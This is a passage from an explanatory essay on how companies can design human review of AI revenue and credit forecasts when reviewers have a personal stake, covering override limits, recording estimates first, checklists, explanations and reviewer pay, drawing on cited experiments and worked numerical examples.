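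The ECB found that risk departments often dominated the process with few checks. It proposes involving finance staff more, because accountants have long experience with losses that nobody can model. However, finance staff may also care most about reported profit. Their experience is a good reason to consult them, but it does little to justify letting them choose the size of the overlay.

A bank can make the judgement easier to examine by calculating an overlay from a named risk. Suppose it has lent €1bn to manufacturers that use a lot of energy. It expects an energy shock to raise their probability of default from 2% to 5%, and expects to lose 40% of the amount owed when a borrower defaults. The extra expected loss is:

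€1,000m × (5% − 2%) × 40% = €12m

Somebody still has to choose the 5%. But managers who want €30m must now say which figure is wrong, and they can't cut the overlay in a weak year without claiming that these manufacturers have become safer. This calculation resembles a practice the ECB recommends, in which banks simulate how a shock would affect borrowers' finances and default rates. According to *Novel Challenges from "Novel Risks"*, by the consultancy d-fine, the ECB has since made new risks in provisioning a supervisory priority for 2026 to 2028.

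### How much discretion to allow

A company can give the reviewer one of three levels of discretion. With no override, the model's number stands unless someone finds an error in the data, in which case the company corrects the data and reruns the model. With a bounded override, the reviewer can change the number by up to a set amount. With full discretion, she can replace it with her own.

The choice depends mainly on what the reviewer knows that the model doesn't, and on whether she has a stake.

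| What the model lacks | Reviewer with no clear stake | Reviewer with a stake |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that anyone can name | No override | No override |
| A specific fact, such as a contract signed on Friday | Bounded override | Bounded override, limited to the measured effect of that fact |
| Most of the relevant data, as with a new product or an unprecedented shock | Full discretion, if results will soon show how she did | Bounded override, calculated by a method chosen in advance |

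The first row covers most forecasts for established products. The company may lose some good hunches by following it, but managers in the study by Choi and colleagues were wrong in about four out of five overrides. The row also applies when a division head cites "momentum in the pipeline" but can't name the deals.

Bounded overrides are useful when head office doesn't know how good a reviewer is. The next table again uses the model with $4m errors and compares the division head with a reviewer who always adds as much as she can.

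| Largest permitted override | Average squared error, division head | Average squared error, reviewer who always adds the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| $1m | 12.5 | 17 |
| $2m | 10 | 20 |
| $4m | 8 | 32 |

A limit of $1m produces a gain of 3.5 if the reviewer is like the division head and a loss of only 1 if she is like the other. Each further increase in the limit adds less to the gain and more to the loss. If head office thinks the two are equally likely, the best limit is about $1.3m. If it had good records of past overrides, it could base the limit on how much they helped.

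The $1.3m depends on the invented errors, but small limits have the same advantage whenever the model is right on average and the reviewer may have useful information. However, a uniform limit would prevent the division head from adding all of a genuine $4m contract. Limiting each override to the documented value of the missing fact avoids this problem if someone without a stake confirms the value.

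A limit on the size of overrides works less well when the forecast is close to a threshold. A $1m limit stops the division head from raising a $100m forecast to $104m, but she can still raise a $103m forecast to $104m and keep her hiring budget. Head office could require independent approval for any override that crosses the threshold, or increase the budget gradually with the forecast so that a $1m change has little effect on it.

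Limits on changing the forecast also don't affect the summer forecast, because the division head left it unchanged. Whether she catches the duplicate order depends on how she is required to examine a forecast she is happy to accept.

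## Setting the order and the rules of the review

To make the division head look for the duplicate order in summer, head office can decide what she sees first, what she has to check, and what she must write down even when she leaves the forecast unchanged.

Most of the evidence on such rules comes from people with nothing to gain from a particular answer, such as online workers reading tables or students making diagnoses, so it is more useful for understanding automation bias than the effects of having a stake. A reviewer with a stake also has a reason to look for ways around each rule.

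### An estimate before the forecast appears

The forecasting system can withhold the model's number until the division head has saved her own estimate, a range around it and a note on what evidence would change it. In spring she might enter $105m, with a range of $101m to $109m, and write that she would lower her estimate to $102m if her largest customer had not renewed by Friday.

If the reviewer sees the AI's $106m forecast first, she only has to decide whether it is plausible, and almost any number close to her expectations is. If she has already entered her own forecast of $102m, she has to explain the $4m gap. Entering her forecast first also means she has to commit to a number every quarter, even when she would rather say nothing.

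Some evidence favours having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's forecast. Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, cite research by Bansal and colleagues in which teams of people and AI did worse when the AI's answer and reasoning appeared before the person had tried the problem. The practitioner's essay *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop* recommends recording a provisional judgement first, and describes this as the easiest change in one redesign of a review process. The essay also acknowledges that this doesn't remove *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees.

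An early estimate also preserves a reviewer's doubts. A reviewer who has written "somewhere between $95m and $110m" will find it harder to claim later that she was sure of $106m. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline. The AI's advice was wrong by design. People with access to it almost stopped declining, whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising errors helped only partly. Because the advice was always wrong, these results show the effect of a bad forecast, not the average effect of seeing one.

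However, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) found that people can still drift towards a wrong answer after recording a first judgement. The study gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, each with two possible answers. Participants entered a probability for each answer, then saw the answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, which they knew was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they had little reason to stick to their first judgements. The division head knows her customers, so she should be less likely to drift from her estimate.

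Her stake is a more serious problem, because she can enter a high estimate. If head office averaged her number with the model's, she could raise a $100m forecast to $104m by entering $108m. Head office should therefore use her estimate only to decide when to ask questions, for example whenever the two numbers differ by more than $3m in either direction. A high estimate would still help her, because it would be far from the model's number in spring, when she wants the model examined more closely, and close to it in summer, when she doesn't. Requiring an estimate therefore protects well against automation bias but only weakly against a stake, although comparing her estimates with results will eventually reveal a long run of high ones.

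The rule also fails if the reviewer knows the model's number beforehand. The analyst who runs the model may tell her, so he shouldn't see the result until she has saved her estimate.

### Keeping the stake out of sight

A reviewer's estimate is less independent if the hiring budget has already influenced it. Ideally, she would form her judgement before learning what she stands to gain.

In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (2023), the economists Silvia Saccardo and Marta Serra-Garcia had participants act as advisers who recommended a product and could earn a commission on one of the options. Some looked at the products before learning about the commission, and others learned about the commission first. Across experiments with more than 9,000 participants, about 30% preferred to see the products first, which made it harder to bend their own judgement. Over 40% preferred to learn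 about the commission first, which made it easier, even when this choice cost them money. The order affected how self-serving participants were only if they got the order they preferred.

A company therefore can't let the reviewer choose the order, since many people would choose the wrong one. The better order may also help less when it is imposed than when people want it. And the division head already knows about the $104m threshold, so the company can't withhold it until later.

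Head office could keep the exact threshold secret until the review is over. Suppose it announces only that it will draw the threshold at random between $101m and $107m. The chance that a reviewed forecast R in this range saves her budget is then:

Chance = (R − 101) ÷ 6

A secret threshold spreads the reviewer's stake over more forecasts but doesn't remove it. If the budget is worth $30,000 to her, raising the forecast from $103m to $104m now gains her $5,000 on average instead of $30,000, so she has much less reason to push for that increase. But a forecast of $106m, which used to be safe, now has a one-in-six chance of falling short, so she also gains from raising that one.

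Hiding the forecast's total during the first part of the check looks more promising. The division head can go through the contracts, renewals and cancellations in the model's data before she sees the total. She would then check the duplicate order without knowing whether the forecast was $102m or $106m. This directly addresses the difference between spring and summer, because she can't be more lenient towards a welcome total if she hasn't seen it.

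She can get round this as well. She may add up the lines herself, and even without a total she knows that adding a missing contract raises the forecast and removing a duplicate lowers it. If she can choose what to look for, she can look only for missing contracts.

### The same checks for $106m as for $100m

A fixed checklist, which the reviewer answers in full every time, removes that choice if every question about an error that makes the forecast too low has a counterpart about one that makes it too high. It pairs "Is any signed contract missing?" with "Does any order appear twice?", and "Which deals could close early?" with "Which could slip into the next quarter?"

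For one quarterly forecast, head office can afford a full check in every quarter. A reviewer with hundreds of product forecasts has to select some, and the selection can create a directional bias even if every check is perfect. Let p be the share of unwelcome forecasts that get a full check and q the share of welcome ones. Suppose, as in the division head's example, that half of the forecasts are unwelcome and $4m too low, half are welcome and $4m too high, and a full check finds every error. Then, in $m:

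Average signed error after review = ½ × [−4(1 − p) + 4(1 − q)] = 2(p − q)

Average absolute error after review = ½ × [4(1 − p) + 4(1 − q)] = 4 − 2(p + q)

| Unwelcome forecasts checked in full | Welcome forecasts checked in full | Average signed error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | +$2.0m | $2.0m |
| 100% | 25% | +$1.5m | $1.5m |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | $2.0m |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

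The first and third rows involve the same amount of work and leave the same average absolute error, but only the first leaves a bias. A company that can check only half of its forecasts can remove the bias by having the system choose them at random before the reviewer sees any numbers. If the model errs more often in one direction, the company may want to check those forecasts more, but it should base that decision on the model's past errors, not on the reviewer's current worries.

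Even if a random draw makes her open the file, she may not read it carefully. In the third row, if she finds only 40% of the errors in the welcome forecasts she checks, the average signed error rises back to +$0.6m. The company could occasionally plant known errors in practice forecasts to see whether she finds the errors that favour her as often as those that don't.

#### When objecting takes more work than agreeing

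Many review systems let a person accept a number with one click but ask for more work if she rejects it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this extra work with 2,784 online workers who checked greenhouse gas figures taken from tables in company reports. The workers believed an AI had extracted the figures, although the researchers had prepared them. Half only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

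The extra work of entering the right figure made workers more inclined to agree with the one they were given. They corrected less and let more wrong figures through, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher in the raw results, at 68% against 66%, and no different once the researchers controlled for workers' characteristics.

This effect on the division head would vary by season. In spring, she will fill in the form if it saves her hiring budget. In summer, the form is one more reason to sign. Head office could make agreeing as much work as disagreeing by asking her to enter the order numbers she has traced, whether or not she changes the forecast. *Bias in the Loop* did not test a version like this, so its effect is unknown.

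A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers made no detectable difference. The bonus was only £0.75, and some of the errors may have been too hard for money to help. Workers caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit but only 31% of those that broke the definitions in their instructions. Checklists for revenue should therefore include questions about definitions, such as whether the company can count a contract's revenue this quarter or only when it delivers.

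#### Aids that didn't help much

A checklist written by the AI may not help the reviewer. Recchia and colleagues gave half of their freelancers a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research into its own answer. Those with the list chose the right answer 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts judged that on average only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Some participants worked through the suggestions, found nothing that contradicted GPT-4, and took this as confirmation.

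The division head could do the same with a long list of harmless questions. It is better to build the list from the model's past mistakes and to word each question so that she has to look for the evidence an error would leave. "Find any two orders with the same customer, date and amount" requires more checking than "Do the orders look reasonable?".

Recchia and colleagues had 192 people discuss difficult questions with a language model in a preliminary experiment. Those who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. The model alone was right 75% of the time. In a longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report that the arguments for both sides did improve accuracy on questions the model had got wrong. A company could ask for the strongest arguments that a forecast is too high and the strongest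 that it is too low. This makes the search less one-sided, but a reviewer with a stake in the outcome can still read both sets of arguments and believe the one she prefers.

#### Reminding reviewers why the work matters

Only one of these aids has evidence from people with an incentive to reach a particular conclusion. In *Mitigating the Influence of Motivated Reasoning on Auditor Judgment*, Zhou (2025) ran an experiment with auditors whose incentives favoured one conclusion. Zhou drew their attention to their *intrinsic motivation*, which is what they find worthwhile in the work itself. These auditors considered more of the evidence against the favoured conclusion, and their incentives influenced their judgements less.

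This targets the division head's failure in summer more closely than a general appeal to be accurate, because it changed which evidence people looked at. It also takes little effort, since she could write one sentence about what she values in getting a forecast right before opening the data. But she chose to run a business rather than to check things for a living, as auditors do, so she may find little in forecasting to be reminded of. The sentence could also become a formality by the third quarter, and it would not stop somebody who knowingly distorts the forecast.

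### Explanations that persuade and figures she can check

AI forecasts increasingly come with a paragraph explaining them, but a field experiment by researchers from Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington gives reason to doubt that these explanations help the reviewer.

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 innovations should go forward. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written explanation. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that the recommendation alone improved decisions. Adding the explanation made people follow the AI more often, but their decisions were no better than those of evaluators without AI. They became particularly likely to follow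 recommendations to reject, including some wrong ones.

In an earlier abstract by Lane and colleagues, however, both groups with AI did better than people working alone, and the explanation added no benefit. So it's uncertain whether explanations eliminated the whole gain from AI, but in both versions they increased compliance without improving quality. "Wrong" here means that an independent expert panel disagreed, since nobody could yet know which innovations would succeed.

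An experiment with a clearer right answer shows both sides of the effect. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, asked 257 medical students to make 3,855 diagnoses with AI advice. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. On these numbers, explanations improve average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 52% of the time:

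4.6 ÷ (4.3 + 4.6) = 0.52

Most models worth using are right more often than that. But a company pays for review to catch wrong forecasts, and explanations made people worse at catching them.

Withholding the AI's reasons altogether goes too far for a revenue forecast, because the division head can't find a duplicate order if she sees only $106m. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) concludes from the experiment by Lane and colleagues that withholding them is the cleanest design for screening. But the kind of explanation probably matters. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports that Vasconcelos and colleagues found explanations could reduce over-reliance when they made the AI's answer easier to check. A list of the orders behind the number would let the division head check it, while a paragraph about "steady renewals and a strong pipeline" would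 mostly make $106m sound right.

The company should therefore give her the list during the check and hold back the paragraph until she has finished. It should also require her to use the list, because Chan's loan officers were more likely to avoid an explanation when their bonus depended on repayment. In *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026), an article carried by Infobae, Chan argues that companies can't leave the use of explanations entirely to individuals whose incentives discourage it. He recommends training employees to review and document explanations and giving them incentives to do so.

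Questioning the model in conversation is a poor substitute for the list. MIT Sloan quotes Hila Lifshitz, who co-wrote the study *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, as saying that systems like GPT-4 become more persuasive when users challenge them. A division head who asks a language model whether it is sure about $106m may get more persuasive arguments for signing.

### Rules for changing the number

After the check, the division head may want to change the forecast. Limiting the size of the change restricts how far her stake can move the forecast, but it could also make her less willing to use the model.

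Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey addressed that worry in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). They let people choose between an imperfect algorithm's forecasts and their own, and paid them for accuracy. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. The size of the changes allowed made little difference, so people seemed to want some control but to be fairly content with a small amount.

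This suggests that a company can keep the limit small without losing its reviewers' cooperation. But these participants wanted to be accurate and had no reason to prefer high forecasts to low ones. A reviewer who needs another $4m won't be satisfied with $1m. In the experiment by Lin, Cheng and Humphreys, managers who disliked a low rating were no more willing to use it when they could adjust the score. A reviewer with a stake can also use the full $1m every quarter, which makes the bias permanent, or ask a colleague to add another $1m. The limit should apply to the forecast's total change, whoever makes it.

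#### Reasons

Motivated reasoning still needs a justification, and requiring a written reason for every override targets that step. The rule works only if someone could check the reason and find it false. "A $4m contract with this customer, signed on Friday, missing from the data" meets that standard, but "momentum in the pipeline" does not, because it fits any forecast.

A reason is much less useful as evidence of why she changed the number. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse data with an AI agent and make a recommendation. For each of four decisions about the analysis, the researchers tossed a coin to decide which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists, who didn't know this, chose the agent's option 86% of the time. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned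 the agent in any answer. More than half felt that the recommendation was more their own than the agent's.

If people can leave out an influence that strong, the division head can write an honest account of her override that never mentions the hiring budget. She can also ask a language model for a good reason. The form should therefore ask for the customer, the amount, the date and the document, so that the review doesn't depend on how persuasively she writes. It should ask for just as much when she accepts a forecast unchanged. Otherwise, objecting will take more work than approving, which will discourage objections.

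#### Facts as inputs

She could also supply the missing fact to the model and let the model recalculate. This prevents a common kind of double counting. Suppose the model already knew that the $4m contract was under negotiation and gave it a 60% chance of closing. Its forecast then already includes $2.4m of the contract, and the signature should add only the rest:

4 × (1 − 0.6) = $1.6m

If she adds $4m to the model's output, the forecast is $2.4m too high, even though she is right that the contract is signed. If she instead marks the contract as signed and reruns the model, the forecast rises by $1.6m.

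The loan officers who re-entered customers' debts show how a reviewer could abuse this. The division head, for example, could report every contract signed since the data closed and none of the cancellations. The entry form should ask for both, and someone with no stake should check each entry against a document. The company should also save the original forecast, which it needs to calculate the override and the forecast value added.

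### Letting reviewers change the weights

In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, managers accepted low ratings more readily when they could change how the algorithm weighted its inputs. Giving the division head the same power would be risky, though, because a small change in the weights can have a large effect on the forecast, as a simple revenue model shows.

Suppose the model adds up signed contracts of $76m and 40% of the $60m in deals under negotiation:

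76 + 0.40 × 60 = $100m

To reach $104m, she needs a weight of 28 ÷ 60, or about 47%. Assuming that 47% of the deals will close would look reasonable. An unexplained $4m on top of the forecast would be harder to defend, although the result is the same. The new weight also stays in the model. If next quarter has $90m of deals under negotiation, it will add $6m to that forecast, with no override on record.

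Changing the weights can increase acceptance of the forecast and introduce bias at the same time, so a company can't tell from a higher acceptance rate whether it has also introduced bias.

The company can keep some of the benefit by changing when she chooses the weight. She could propose one once a year, before the new data arrive, and the company could test it on past quarters. If 40% of such deals closed over the past three years, she would need to explain why the next year will be different. She could also try weights on a copy of the model with old data, which might help her understand the model without changing the official forecast. It is unclear whether this would be enough, since time spent experimenting did not predict use in the study by Lin and colleagues.

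### The $100m forecast in spring

On Monday morning, the system runs the model on a saved copy of the data and stores the result, $100m, where neither the analyst nor the division head can see it. She writes her sentence about why the forecast matters and enters an estimate of $105m, with a range of $101m to $109m. She adds that losing her largest customer's renewal would lower her estimate to $102m.

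The system then shows her the orders, renewals and cancellations without a total. She works through the paired questions and enters the order numbers she has traced. No order appears twice, and the renewal has come in. But a $4m contract she remembers signing is missing, and the model has no record of the negotiations either. She enters the customer, amount and date and attaches the contract, and a colleague in finance with no stake in the outcome confirms it.

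The model runs again with the contract included, and the system shows both forecasts, $100m without the contract and $104m with it. Her estimate is within $3m of the new forecast, so she faces no further questions about the gap. She would like to add another $1m as a cushion, since $104m is only just enough to protect her hiring budget, but the form requires a customer and a document, and she has neither. The reviewed forecast is therefore $104m, with a recorded override of +$4m and a reason that anyone can check.

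In summer she goes through the same steps. The model's stored result is $106m and she estimates $105m, so comparing the two totals would not reveal a problem. But the checklist also has a question about orders with the same customer, date and amount, and there are two. If she reports them, the model's forecast falls to $102m and she loses the budget. She may well guess this, because removing an order can only lower the total. To hide the duplicate, however, she would have to enter the same order twice and sign the form, and a colleague could find it in a minute.

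She can still easily protect the budget by leaving out what only she knows. If a customer has told her by phone that he is about to cancel, she can leave the line for cancellations empty.

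## Choosing, paying and supervising the reviewers

Whether the division head reports a cancellation that only she knows about depends largely on what she would lose, and a checklist can't make her report it. Head office can remove her stake, offset it by paying her for accuracy, or add a second reviewer who doesn't share it. The best evidence comes from bank lending, where researchers can see which loans later default, though the loan officers were assessing borrowers rather than AI forecasts.

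### Taking the stake away

Head office could base the hiring budget on the division's actual revenue over the past four quarters instead of the reviewed forecast. The division head can't change that figure by arguing about the pipeline. But hiring would lag, because a contract signed on Friday wouldn't count until the revenue arrived. If head office used the model's unedited forecast, her overrides would no longer affect the budget, but she would have a reason to influence the model's input data.

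One of the largest US commercial banks did the opposite and gave some loan officers a stake in their lending decisions. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studied this 2005 pilot, which covered more than 130 small-business loan officers in New England. About half kept their fixed salaries. The rest received 80% of their old salary plus a bonus based on the amount they lent, the number of loans and how quickly they decided. Officers were grouped by which of two old personnel systems held their records. This wasn't random, but the two groups had received similar applications and made similar decisions the year before.

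Officers on volume pay made 31% more loans than those on salary, and their loans were 15% larger. The default rate rose by 24%. Neither the number nor the quality of applications increased, so the officers had not found new customers. The approved loans had similar credit scores and internal risk ratings to those approved before. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers overlooked unfavourable *soft information*, such as doubts raised by an interview. The division head's cancellation is also soft information, because the model's data don't contain it and she gains by leaving it out.

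As a safeguard, the bank took away officers' right to the bonus if a later check found unsatisfactory work on more than 5% of their approvals. This didn't prevent the rise in defaults, perhaps because such a check can't easily find doubts that officers didn't record.

For the officers on volume pay, statistical predictions of default also failed on unusually large loans, which had been rare in the past, though they still worked for loans of a normal size. An AI forecast could become less accurate in the same way after a change in pay, because the model learned from decisions people made under the old plan. A company that changes its reviewers' pay should therefore test the model again.

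*Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, an earlier version of the study, reports that the bank's risk managers monitored the pilot monthly and warned in early 2006 that defaults were higher than expected. The bank then ended the pilot and put everyone back on salary. Agarwal and Ben-David had no data from after that point, so they show the harm from adding a stake but could not test whether removing it reversed the harm.

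In that version, they also found it hard to tell whether the bonus had cost the bank more than it brought in. The average loan was still profitable, although about 10% of the loans made under the bonus probably lost money. Inflating a forecast has no comparable benefit because it doesn't bring in any revenue.

### Penalties, delays and money to lose

*Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2012) tested several pay schemes on experienced loan officers from Indian banks. The officers judged real past applications for small-business loans, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid. Each session had six applications and a randomly assigned pay scheme. In the comparison scheme, an officer earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that was repaid, nothing for approving one that defaulted, and 10 rupees for declining.

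| Pay scheme | Effect on approvals | Effect on the officers' ratings of borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for every approved loan | Up about 8 percentage points | Up by as much as 0.16 standard deviations |
| 50 or 100 rupees for an approved loan that is repaid, otherwise nothing | Up 9 to 15 points | Up by as much as 0.3 standard deviations |
| Reward for loans that are repaid, penalty for defaults | Slightly down overall, and about 11 points down for loans that defaulted | No inflation reported |

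The officers rated each borrower before deciding on the loan, and the ratings did not affect their pay. Yet the officers inflated every part of the rating, including measures based on accounts, such as how easily a borrower could cover interest payments. Cole and colleagues think officers changed their beliefs because they were uncomfortable approving loans they considered bad. Some may instead have wanted their ratings to match their decisions. The division head's stake could similarly affect her view of each deal under negotiation before she considers the total.

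The largest increase in ratings came from a bonus that depended on repayment. Officers earned it when loans they approved were repaid but got nothing for declining bad loans, so they did best by approving everything. Paying the division head a bonus whenever revenue reached her forecast would be a similar mistake, because she could earn it most safely by forecasting low.

Loan officers who were penalized for defaults opened about 0.4 more sections of each file, compared with an average of five. When officers had to pay to open most sections, the penalties led them to open 0.8 to 1.2 more, compared with an average of four. The penalties raised profit per loan by up to 3.5% of the median loan size, whereas paying officers for loan volume reduced it by up to 5%.

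Delaying payment by three months weakened these effects. Measures of the officers' effort fell by 5% to 14%, and the quality of their loans fell somewhat too. But the delay also reduced the harm from volume pay, so it seems to weaken both good and bad incentives. This is a problem for a quarterly forecast, because head office can't pay for accuracy until the quarter ends, while the hiring budget arrives at once. Head office could hold back part of the budget until the revenue comes in.

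In some sessions, officers started with 200 rupees that they could lose through bad decisions, similar to a *clawback*, in which an employer takes back pay after a bad result. The effects on effort and lending were modest at most, and the researchers detected no systematic difference in profit.

A company that chooses conscientious reviewers still needs to get their pay right. Among 53 officers who took a personality test, the more conscientious and agreeable ones spent more on information. But Cole and colleagues report, in the version the Journal of Finance accepted, that personality had little effect on how officers responded to incentives. A company can use a personality test to find reviewers who work harder, but probably not to find reviewers who won't be influenced by a stake in the outcome.

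### How large an accuracy bonus would have to be

Suppose head office pays the division head a bonus of B dollars, less k dollars for every $1m by which her forecast misses. With R for the reviewed forecast and A for actual revenue, both in $m:

Bonus = B − k × |R − A|

A reviewer expects $100m, but she needs a forecast of $104m to keep her hiring budget and would give up $30,000 to keep it. Her pay falls by k dollars for each $1m of forecast error. If she were certain of $100m, adding $4m would cost her 4 × k dollars, so k would have to be more than $7,500 to deter her from inflating the forecast.

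But revenue is uncertain, and it will sometimes exceed her expectation by enough to make the inflated forecast more accurate. Adding $4m therefore increases her expected error by less than $4m. The table assumes that revenue is normally distributed around $100m.

| Standard deviation of revenue | Expected error, forecast of $100m | Expected error, forecast of $104m | Smallest k that offsets the budget |
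|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $4.0m | $7,500 |
| $2m | $1.6m | $4.0m | $12,300 |
| $4m | $3.2m | $4.7m | $20,300 |
| $8m | $6.4m | $7.2m | $38,400 |

Head office has to pay more when revenue is harder to predict, which is also when the reviewer can most easily defend an extra $4m.

Unavoidable forecasting errors make the plan even more expensive. If those errors have a standard deviation of $4m and k is $20,300, an honest forecaster would lose about $65,000 on average. B must be larger than this, or her bonus will often fall to zero, after which a bigger miss costs her nothing.

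Paying her for forecast value added would remove most of this problem. She would earn k × (|M − A| − |R − A|), where M is the model's forecast, so a surprise wouldn't affect her pay if she kept that forecast. The smallest effective k would be the same, because her choice of R doesn't change the model's error. However, she would benefit from a poor model, so she should have no control over it.

Reducing the stake is cheaper. If the budget were worth only $5,000 to her, k could fall from $20,300 to about $3,400. A token bonus is unlikely to achieve much. In *Bias in the Loop*, a £0.75 prize made no detectable difference to the workers, even though they had no stake to overcome.

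The calculation also assumes that she knows $100m is the better forecast. If she has persuaded herself that revenue will be $104m, she will think that forecasting $104m is best for both the accuracy bonus and the hiring budget. Participants in the investor experiments leaned towards the result that suited them even when they were paid for accuracy. Accuracy pay may still encourage a reviewer to look harder, as penalties did for the loan officers.

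### A second reviewer in another city

Many banks pay their loan officers by loan volume and have someone else check the risk. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, examined about 75,000 mortgage applications at a major European bank from 2008 to 2011. Loan officers could approve the safer applications themselves. A risk manager made the final decision on riskier ones, based on the documents and on emails and calls with the loan officer.

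The bank rated applicants from 1 (best) to 12. From May 2009, applicants who wanted to borrow 90% to 100% of a property's value needed a risk manager's approval if they were rated 6 to 8, but not if they were rated 1 to 5. Berg used this cut-off for a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares cases just on either side of a threshold. Borrowers rated 6 should be slightly riskier than those rated 5, so if they default much less often, the cause is probably something that changes at the threshold.

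Loans that involved a risk manager defaulted less often, at 2.54% compared with 4.36%. After allowing for the trend in defaults on each side of the cut-off, Berg estimates that involving a risk manager reduced the odds of default by 66%, which lowered the default rate by about 2.8 percentage points.

This method works only if nothing else changes at the cut-off and loan officers can't push applicants across it. The bank's staff confirmed to Berg that they used the cut-off for nothing else, and defaults had shown no such drop there before May 2009. Loan officers could still change the data to avoid a review. To correct for this, Berg classified applications by the figures officers first entered, and the estimated effect shrank only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

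Ratings were whole numbers, so borrowers on either side of the cut-off were slightly less similar than the method ideally requires. But Berg also compared the kinds of loan that first needed approval in May 2009 with those whose rules did not change, and found a similar reduction of about 60% in the odds of default.

Some of the improvement came from lending less. About 43% of applications that didn't need a risk manager became loans, compared with 28% of those that did. Berg therefore estimates how the rejected loans would have performed. Let p be the default rate if the bank had made all the loans. If risk managers turn away a third of them and halve the default rate on the rest, the rejected loans must have a default rate of 2p:

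⅔ × p/2 + ⅓ × 2p = p

If p is 5% over two years, the formula implies that 10% of the rejected loans would have defaulted, or about 5% a year. Berg's text gives 15% over two years, which doesn't follow from the formula. The bank expected to recover about 69% of the money on loans that needed approval, so it would have lost roughly 1.6% a year on the rejected ones, compared with a margin of about 1%. Rejecting them still looks right, though less clearly than Berg suggests.

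The risk managers were not entirely neutral. They received a fixed salary, but the bank blamed them when too many loans defaulted, which gave them a reason to reject applications. An implicit commitment to accept a certain share counteracted this, and they accepted about 80%. Berg attributes the benefit to the opposing incentives and found no sign that it depended on the loan officer's experience. However, the study can't fully separate the effect of opposing incentives from the value of a second look.

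For the revenue forecast, head office could add the treasurer as a second reviewer. He has to find cash at short notice when revenue is below forecast, so he would have a strong reason to look for the duplicate order in summer. Both reviewers should submit documented facts rather than competing numbers, which each would have a reason to exaggerate.

Adding a second reviewer doesn't always help. At the New England bank, the branch manager and the loan officer made credit decisions together, and the manager's pay depended on the success of those decisions, not on volume. Defaults still rose, possibly because the manager worked in the same branch as the loan officer. The European bank's risk managers, by contrast, worked in another city and decided alone. Two banks are too few to settle this, but they suggest that the second reviewer should have the authority to refuse and some distance from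 the first.

### What an independent reviewer misses

Distance also limits what a reviewer knows. The risk managers never spoke to borrowers, and they could use a loan officer's impressions only if they trusted the officer. A colleague in finance with no stake in the revenue forecast would have the same difficulty. He would find the duplicate order in summer but not the missing contract in spring, because he would be working only from the data.

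| Reviewer | Signed error, spring | Signed error, summer | Average signed error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division head alone | 0 | +$4m | +$2m | $2m |
| Finance colleague alone | −$4m | 0 | −$2m | $2m |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the division head with the colleague would make the forecasts $2m too low on average instead of $2m too high, even though the colleague doesn't care whether they are high or low. His errors come from what the data happen to leave out. If the data left out a cancellation instead of a contract, his forecast would be too high.

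In the table, using both reviewers works because each finds what the other misses. It doesn't help when only the division head knows about a cancellation, and supervision might even make her less open. Berg cites research by Brown and colleagues in which loan officers responded to controls by inflating soft information.

Rotating reviewers between accounts may help. Berg describes work by Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, who found that moving loan officers between borrowers reduced their tendency to hide bad news about loans they had made earlier. A division head who knows that somebody else will soon take over her largest accounts has less to gain from hiding a cancellation, because her successor will hear about it. The company would lose some knowledge of its customers with each rotation, so it may make sense to rotate only the accounts that affect the forecast most.

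### Whom the reviewer answers to

The division head may also behave differently if she has to explain her forecast to someone, depending partly on what that person wants to hear. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) reviews research in which people who expected to justify a decision examined the evidence more critically but also tailored their conclusions to their audience. If her boss is hoping for growth, having to justify her forecast to him may lead her to raise it. She should answer to someone who will check her evidence and has no preferred number.

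Aghazadeh and colleagues tested how accountability affects the way people use an algorithm. Members of the general public estimated the value of a house, received an estimate from either an algorithm or an estate agent, and could then revise their own. Some had to decide whether to sell the house, which is an *operating decision*. Others had to state its value on a business loan application, which is a *reporting decision* because an outsider relies on the figure.

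The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who starts at $300,000, receives advice of $340,000 and ends at $320,000 has a weight of 0.5.

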